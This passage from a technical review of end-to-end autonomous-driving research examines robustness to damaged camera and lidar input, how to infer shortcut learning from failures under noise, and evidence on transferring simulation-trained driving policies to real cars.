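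### Results with camera, lidar or both damaged

Tao and colleagues tested VG-SAF on the 36 routes of Longest6. For each route, they randomly picked one camera fault and one lidar fault, then applied them to one or both sensors in every frame. The table gives the driving score averaged over three runs.

| Policy | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 | – | – |
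| Lidar only | – | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weight | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

VG-SAF leads TransFuser by 10.5, 8.5 and 13.7 points. It also completes more of each route, but most of the gain comes from fewer or milder infractions. With three runs and standard deviations of 5 to 7 points, the lead is about 1.7 standard errors for damaged lidar and 2.6 for both. VG-SAF leads in all three cases, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

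Weighting the two sensors equally did no better than using one damaged sensor alone, even when the other sensor was intact. Tao and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which lets the damaged data spoil the clean data. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why adding a clean sensor brought no benefit.

The comparison has no results on clean input, so some of VG-SAF's lead may exist because it drives better in general than this version of TransFuser, not because it handles damaged input better. All the policies used the same training data, but the paper does not specify whether the baselines also trained on the simulated faults. If they didn't, the lead may come as much from VG-SAF's training on faults as from its gates.

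A separate experiment switched the gates on and off in the same trained network. With about half of both inputs damaged, the median error in the planned positions was about 1.3 m without either factor, 0.4 m with the trust factor and 0.3 m with both. This is better evidence that the gates matter, but it may exaggerate their value. On clean input, the gates multiply camera features by about 0.50 and lidar features by about 0.25 on average, so switching them off gives the planner features two to four times as strong as those it trained on.

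The reliability estimates also have gaps. Color shift raised the camera's variance by only 10%, so the method barely detected it. When both sensors were damaged, the weight on the camera kept rising as the damage worsened, because the lidar variance rose more sharply. After the total loss of a sensor, the method can no longer identify which cells are reliable. Tao and colleagues suggest adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback policy.

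### Faults from the same catalogue

The faults in the driving tests came from the catalogue used to train VG-SAF. The routes and random seeds were new, and some of the damage was more severe than in training. Mud, for example, had an average severity of 5–30% in training and about 59% in some tests. The results show that the method can handle new and more severe examples of familiar faults, but not that it can handle unfamiliar kinds.

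The experiment with the gates used other masks, either random pixels or ellipses. But the simulated mud in training also consisted of ellipses, so half of the test was fairly similar to the training data. The experiment measured errors in planned positions, not driving scores.

A stricter test would leave each of the thirteen fault types out of training in turn and evaluate the method on the omitted type. Even that would not show how the method would perform on real faults, which may differ from simulated ones. In the real-car study, the original camera network finished a short route with the most severe synthetic raindrops but failed all three attempts at a longer version of the route with real raindrops.

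### From a failure under noise to a shortcut

It is tempting to conclude from a fall in score under noise that a policy relied on a shortcut. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The policy drives well on clean input.
2. It drives much worse on the same routes with noisy input.
3. The noisy input still contains what a driver needs.
4. A policy that relied on the right features would have recognised them in the noisy input.
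5. Therefore, the policy relied on a shortcut.

A closed-loop test can establish the first two premises if the score measures driving quality. A car that slows down or stops because it can't make out the road may be acting correctly. *Beyond Infraction Scores* points out that metrics based on reaching the goal cannot distinguish a correct stop from a failure. Slowing down can also lower the score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes one Bench2Drive protocol that multiplies the score by 0.70 for each minimum-speed infraction, so two infractions reduce a score of 100 to 49.

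The third premise often fails because noise can remove information that any driver would need. Suppose a traffic light covers n pixels, red and green differ by d brightness levels in one color channel, and independent Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ. If both colors are equally likely, even the best possible observer gets the color wrong with probability

Φ( −√n · d / (2σ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a distant light with n = 4 and d = σ = 50, this is Φ(−1), or 16%. For a van with the same contrast against the road and an area of 10,000 pixels, the error is practically zero. The same noise can therefore hide the light and leave the van obvious. A policy that runs the red light in this case may have been using exactly the right feature.

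When the camera fails completely, a policy left with only lidar has to guess the color of a traffic light or infer it from other traffic, because lidar doesn't measure it. If VG-SAF's tests sampled the eight camera faults equally often, about one route in eight had no usable camera image.

The fourth premise can fail even when the sensor data still contains all the information. A network trained on clean images may correctly use a traffic light's colour to decide when to stop, yet fail to recognise red through noise it never saw in training. This is a lack of robustness rather than a shortcut, because the light's colour is the actual reason to stop.

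### Controls that repair the argument

If a person could drive well from the same damaged images, that would show that the images contain enough information. The comparison is fair only if the person gets the same sensors and the same number of frames as the policy. In the traffic light example, combining ten frames with independent noise lowers the best possible error from 16% to 0.08%. A person watching video could combine frames to some extent, but a policy that receives one frame at a time could not.

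A retrained policy can also serve as the reference. Lambertenghi and colleagues added one randomly altered copy of each training image and retrained their camera network. They then drove the street three times in each of several real conditions.

| Condition | Original network, runs finished | Retrained network, runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
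| Mud on the windshield | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The retrained network had the same design and kind of camera input, so the images must still have contained enough information for this street. This strongly supports the third premise, although both networks had trained on the same street and may have learned it well. The result also shows that training on synthetic faults can help with real ones.

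If a retrained policy succeeds in this control, the information was there, but if it fails, either the information may be gone or the training may have been inadequate. In Fang and colleagues' tests, SparseDriveV2 lost 42 points to noise and regained 5 through adaptation. This suggests that some usable information remained, but the other 37 points could reflect either missing information or inadequate adaptation.

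With either reference, the fourth premise remains doubtful, since the original network could have failed because the noise was unfamiliar. Testing that premise requires altering one suspected cue while leaving the task information intact. For example, to find out whether a policy relies on traffic cones instead of the obstacle behind them, an experimenter could blur only the cones, then only the obstacle, and then only an equally large patch of empty sidewalk. If the policy fails to swerve only when the cones are blurred, it depends on the cones. If blurring the sidewalk has the same effect, the policy is reacting to the blur itself.

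A policy can score well under noise and still rely on a shortcut. A row of bright cones may still be recognisable in a noisy image, so a policy that swerves at cones would keep doing so. Camera noise also has no effect on exact route points. TCP receives these points, and its score fell by only 2.4 under the most severe noise. Its clean score of 54.6 is close to the 48.6 that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' blind baseline reached on Dev10 by steering towards the route points. TCP may have been robust to the noise because it made little use of the camera on these routes. Repeating the test with a black image would show how much of its score depends on the camera.

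## From simulated sensors to real ones

Chen and colleagues wrote that any sim-to-real method could move their camera-based student to the physical world. They didn't try one, and they ran all their experiments in CARLA.

A real car can supply the same kinds of input, but its camera images look different from simulated ones. The student failed 30% of the empty routes in CARLA when only the weather changed, and real streets differ from CARLA in much more than weather.

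Outside driving, students of privileged teachers work on real robots. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) cites robot hands that grasp objects and humanoid robots that walk and handle things, but adds that a strong teacher doesn't guarantee an equally capable student. The evidence for driving is more limited. The real-vehicle tests below took place on roads without traffic, with a model truck, and in parking lots, and none of them put such a student into ordinary city traffic.

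*DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives practical reasons for not running that test. Traffic at a real intersection never repeats, so two policies can't face the same situation, and staging the traffic could endanger other road users. The test would also require fitting the policy into the car's computer, matching the sensors and replacing CARLA's control interface.

### A road mask between camera and policy

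Two teams had run simulation-trained policies on real roads before *Learning by cheating* appeared. Both teams' policies learned from demonstrations by a program that read the simulator's ground truth, so they already had a privileged teacher.

Müller, Koltun and colleagues (2018), in *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, put a simplified picture between the camera and the policy. Their system works in three steps:

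1. A segmentation network labels each pixel as road or not road.
2. The policy takes this mask and a command, and outputs the directions of two waypoints, 5 m and 20 m away.
3. A feedback controller steers towards the nearer waypoint.

The segmentation mask contains no texture, light or weather, so the policy can't learn to depend on them directly. The policy learned from 28 hours of CARLA driving without traffic. The segmentation network learned from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled photos of real streets, and Müller and colleagues used the same network in CARLA and on the road. The policy therefore trained with the mistakes of a real perception system, unlike Roach, the teacher that failed on predicted maps.

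A segmentation network trained on CARLA images reached an overlap of 97.5% with the true road in CARLA but only 56.7% on real photos. A network trained on real photos from Cityscapes reached 92.2% in CARLA and 87.4% on real photos. Segmentation transferred far better from real photos to CARLA than the reverse, probably because Cityscapes is so varied.

The vehicle was a one-fifth-scale truck. In 11 trials of 10 to 50 m, the best policy that took camera images directly finished three, and training in varied weather didn't help. The policy that took the mask finished nine, or all 11 when its training included randomly altered images. On three longer routes of about 1 km each, it missed four of 23 turns, made each missed turn on the second try, and once got stuck on a curb.

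This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the mask, because only the system with the mask had learned from real photos. A fairer baseline would have processed camera images with a vision network trained on Cityscapes. The mask also leaves out lane markings, traffic lights and moving vehicles, which a policy for city driving would need, but each channel added to the mask is another possible source of perception errors.

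### Translating between simulated and real images

Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, kept the camera image and trained a network to translate it. They had about 60,000 simulated frames with steering labels and 58,000 real frames without any.

One encoder turns simulated images into a code Z, and another does the same for real images. Decoders can turn Z back into either kind of image, while the steering network receives only Z. Training penalises steering errors on the simulated images. It also penalises images that change when translated to the other kind and back, and translations that a separate network can tell from genuine images. If this works, a left bend gets the same code in simulated and real images, and the steering learned in simulation applies to both.

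The teacher was a simple controller that read the exact distance to the lane centre. The camera also shows the lane, so this test gives little evidence about teachers that react to hidden objects.

Bewley and colleagues tested several methods on a real car at 10 km/h, on a private 250 m one-lane road without traffic. The steering error in the table is averaged over recorded real images, with bends and straights weighted equally.

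| Method | Distance per intervention | Steering error |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive straight | 23 m | 0.093 |
| Simulation-trained policy, no adaptation | 9 m | 0.272 |
| Translate real images to the simulated style while driving | 10 m | 0.234 |
| Train on simulated images translated to the real style | 28 m | 0.045 |
| Align the features without translating images | 15 m | 0.071 |
| Learn translation and steering together | no intervention in 3 km | 0.087 |

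Without adaptation, the policy did worse than a car that never steers. The last method drove 3 km without help, although its steering error was barely lower than that of driving straight and almost twice that of the policy that needed help every 28 m. As in Lambertenghi and colleagues' street tests, open-loop error poorly predicted how well the policies drove.

The unlabelled real frames came from the test road, so the network had seen that road but had not been shown how to steer on it. Bewley and colleagues also tested the car on side streets in Cambridge when there was no other traffic, but gave no success rate. They found that it drove properly only when the images were translated correctly. When the network rendered a car in the image as a footpath, the safety driver had to step in.

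*Imitation Learning for Generalizable Self-driving Policy with Sim-to-real Transfer* (2022) later applied the same idea on a smaller scale, in Duckietown, a model town for small robots. Policies trained in the simulator failed to follow the lane in the physical town, so the project turned to domain randomization and a shared code like Z.

### Simulated images as additional training data

With large public recordings of human driving now available, a simulator no longer has to supply all the training data. Nguyen and colleagues used CARLA data to supplement real recordings when training LTFv6, the camera-only form of TransFuser v6. They matched CARLA's cameras and lighting to those of each target benchmark and recorded scenes with dense traffic.

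For NAVSIM, the benchmark of real recordings that the appearance tests also used, the training data combined real frames with 100,000 CARLA frames. The CARLA frames were phased out over the first 30 passes through the data, and the next 90 passes used only real frames. For Waymo's end-to-end benchmark, LTFv6 trained on CARLA for 30 passes and then on Waymo's recordings for 30 more.

| Benchmark | Policy that knows only the car's own state | LTFv6, real data only | LTFv6, with CARLA images | Reference driver |
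|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 65.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 94.5 |
| NAVSIM v2 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 31.4 | 51.3 |
| Waymo end-to-end | 7.31 | 7.51 | 7.76 | 8.10 |

All three scores rose, closing about 11%, 13% and 42% of the distance to the reference, which is a human driver except on NAVSIM v2, where it is a planner with privileged information. The Waymo gain of 0.25 points is larger than it looks, because only 0.79 points separate the human drivers from a policy that sees nothing.

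Nguyen and colleagues used only the perception labels from CARLA, such as where the road and other vehicles are. They left out the CARLA teacher's driving because its style differs from that of the human drivers in the real recordings. LTFv6 learned to plan from the paths those humans drove.

The gains are therefore good evidence that training on rendered images helps a network interpret real ones. They don't show that a lane change or an emergency stop learned in CARLA works on a real road, because the CARLA data didn't teach LTFv6 to do either. For the same reason, the restricted view of LEAD's teacher can't explain the gains. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not combined human and simulated driving in training or shown a closed-loop benefit in the real world. A useful control would replace the CARLA frames with the same number of additional labelled real frames, to measure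 how much a simulated image helps compared with a real one.

CARLA's images do much worse as a complete replacement for real ones. Yu and colleagues built copies of 15 intersections in Beijing and loaded them into CARLA. They trained a camera-based detector on the simulated images and tested it on nuScenes, a collection of real recordings. It scored 0.632 for vehicles in the simulated intersections but 0.129 on nuScenes. A detector trained on nuScenes scored 0.591 there. The copies had realistic road layouts and traffic movements recorded from real traffic, but CARLA's engine still rendered the images.

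Yu and colleagues attribute the fall from 0.591 to 0.129 mainly to the difference in sensor data and, to a lesser degree, to the different surroundings. They note that detectors also lose accuracy when moved between two real cars with different cameras, but they didn't measure that loss, so it is unclear how much of the fall is specific to simulation.

### Simulators rebuilt from recordings

A simulator can avoid game-engine graphics by reconstructing a real scene from photos. Early methods of this kind, called neural rendering, train a network to give the color and density of every point in space. Many newer simulators use Gaussian splatting, which is faster. It represents the scene as a large number of soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids, each with a position, shape, color and opacity. To draw a pixel, the renderer sorts the ellipsoids that cover it from front to back and adds up their colors:

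C = Σᵢ cᵢ · αᵢ · Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the color of ellipsoid i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. If the first ellipsoid has an opacity of 0.6 and the second 0.5, the first contributes 60% of the color and the second contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, which leaves 20% for whatever lies behind them. Training adjusts the ellipsoids until the drawn images match the recorded ones.

Reconstructing scenes from real recordings removes some of the uniformity of game-engine images, because each stop sign has its own scratches and each stretch of asphalt its own stains. The images also keep some of the real camera's characteristics. But a reconstruction normally keeps the weather and light of the original recording, and the traffic may not respond to the policy. In AlpaSim, a simulator from NVIDIA, scenes last 20 seconds and the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does.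 A car behind won't brake for it, so AlpaSim doesn't count rear-end collisions against the policy.

Reconstruction also creates a new problem, because the photos show the scene only from where the camera has been. If the simulated car is y metres to the side of the recorded path, the direction from which it views an object x metres ahead changes by arctan(y/x). At 2 m to the side, that is 11 degrees for a parked car 10 m ahead and 2 degrees for one 50 m ahead. The renderer therefore draws nearby objects worst, since it has to show sides of them that appear in few or no photos, and the result can be smeared or full of holes. AlpaSim fails any drive that leaves a 4 m corridor around the recorded path, because the images beyond it are too poor for a fair test.

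These flaws could themselves become a shortcut. The image gets worse as the car strays from the path recorded by a human driver, so a smeared image indicates that the car is off course. A policy could learn to steer until the image is sharp again, which would be useless on a real road, where the image stays sharp even when the car drifts off course. None of the studies discussed here tests for this. One test would be to smear the images while the car is exactly on the recorded path and see whether it swerves.

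### Training in reconstructed scenes

*RAD* (2025) tentatively claims to present the first end-to-end driving policy trained by reinforcement learning in photorealistic Gaussian-splatting scenes. Rendering makes such training compute-intensive, so in *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) returned to using a privileged teacher. The teacher learned by reinforcement in a simulator without images, using exact maps and bounding boxes. It then trained a camera-based student on-policy, as in *Learning by cheating*, as the student drove through AlpaSim's reconstructed scenes.

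The approach was applied to LTFv6 and to VaVAM, a policy built on a video model. Both were trained on 1,669 scenes and tested on 441 others. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road or the corridor. Otherwise, the score depends on how much of the route the car completes, with full marks from 80%.

| Training in reconstructed scenes | LTFv6 | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 3.9 |
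| Copy the recorded human driving | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Drive, with corrections back to the recorded path | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| Drive, with corrections from the teacher | 41.8 | 37.1 |

Da Col and colleagues describe the last row as improvements by factors of 1.6 for LTFv6 and 9.5 for VaVAM. Much of VaVAM's increase, however, came from adapting to the rendered images and the new roads, since it gained 21 of its 33 points just by copying human drivers in these scenes. The teacher added 9 points for LTFv6 and 6 for VaVAM compared with corrections back to the recorded path.

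Copying human drivers halved LTFv6's score, although it cut the average error of the planned positions from 4.34 m to 0.60 m. As in Bewley and colleagues' rural-road tests, lower open-loop error accompanied worse performance.

Some of VaVAM's problems were also unrelated to images. The model doesn't receive its own speed as an input, and fewer than 1% of the scenes in its original driving data had speeds above 50 km/h, compared with 22% of AlpaSim's. On highways, it planned speeds far below the car's actual speed. This required impossibly hard braking, and the controller swerved when it tried to follow the plan. Using a controller that respected the limits of tire grip raised the trained policy's score from 37.1 to 50.6.

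The teacher scored 64.8 in AlpaSim, well above either student. To find out why, Da Col and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which both teacher and student read exact maps and objects. The teacher scored 93.3, a student that output steering and acceleration scored 93.0, and a student that output waypoints scored 87.8. So the method can pass on nearly all of a teacher's skill when the inputs are the same. The camera input is therefore a likely cause of much of the gap in AlpaSim, but the students there also trained for less time and with most of their weights frozen.

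Da Col and colleagues froze the vision networks to keep them from adapting to rendering flaws, though the planning layers could still learn to respond to those flaws. In the only test on real images, which was open-loop, the students' plans were further from the human drivers' after training with the teacher than after either of the other methods. That distance predicts driving poorly, so the result doesn't show that the students got worse, but nor is there evidence that the improvement would carry over to a real car.

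*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* comes closer to testing whether driving behaviour itself can transfer. Its policy learned to drive from a privileged teacher in a simulated world of plain boxes. Its developers then retrained only the vision network, using pairs of real and simulated images, so that real photos produced the features the planning layers had learned to use. The simulator thus supplied the driving behaviour and the real images only the appearance, which reverses their roles in LEAD's real-data tests.

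In HUGSIM, another simulator rebuilt from recordings, the policy averaged 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. The best rival, a version of the human-trained network that added a method called SimScale, was close behind at 38.1. The policy from the box world was far ahead of the ordinary human-trained one on medium scenes, at 51.9 to 34.6, but far behind on the most extreme ones, at 21.6 to 32.5. Still, it drove about as well on average without having learned any driving from humans. This is the best evidence here that behaviour learned in simulation can work with realistic images, although HUGSIM's images are also renderings.

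### From a scanned garage to a real car

In *REAP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved a policy from simulation to a real car for the slower task of parking. The policy takes images from surround cameras and learns mainly from reward. During training, a second network uses exact bird's-eye-view maps to evaluate the policy's actions, and early on the policy also imitates a rule-based planner. Privileged information shapes the policy through both the second network and the planner, but the car needs neither after training.

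Li and colleagues scanned two underground garages and two outdoor lots and built two simulators from the scans, one using Gaussian splatting and the other an ordinary mesh of textured triangles. They trained one policy in each simulator and a third in garage-like scenes in CARLA. Each policy then made 20 attempts with the real car, five at each scanned site.

| Simulator used for training | Success in simulation | Success with the real car |
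|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 79.5% | 0% |
| Mesh built from scans | 76.0% | 45% |
| Gaussian splatting built from scans | 82.5% | 70% |

The three policies performed about equally well in simulation, but the one trained in CARLA couldn't park a real car at all. Li and colleagues conclude that photorealistic images are critical for transfer, which is more than the table supports. The CARLA policy was the only one not trained in copies of the test sites, so unfamiliar surroundings may have caused part of its failure. Comparing the other two policies is fairer because they differed only in how the simulator represented and drew the same places. They parked successfully 9 and 14 times out of 20, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors that could be due to chance.

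In a larger test of the complete system, the car made 20 attempts at each site. It succeeded in 75% of attempts at the four ordinary sites, compared with 83.5% in simulation. In a mechanical parking slot 2.1 m wide, which left about 10 cm on each side of the car, it succeeded in 55% of attempts, compared with 70% in simulation. At each site, between 5% and 25% of attempts ended in a collision.

Li and colleagues attribute most of this loss to the real car's steering and speed control, which their simulator doesn't model fully, so better images alone would not remove it. The policy had also practised in all five sites. Repeating the test in an unscanned garage would show how much of its success depends on knowing the place.
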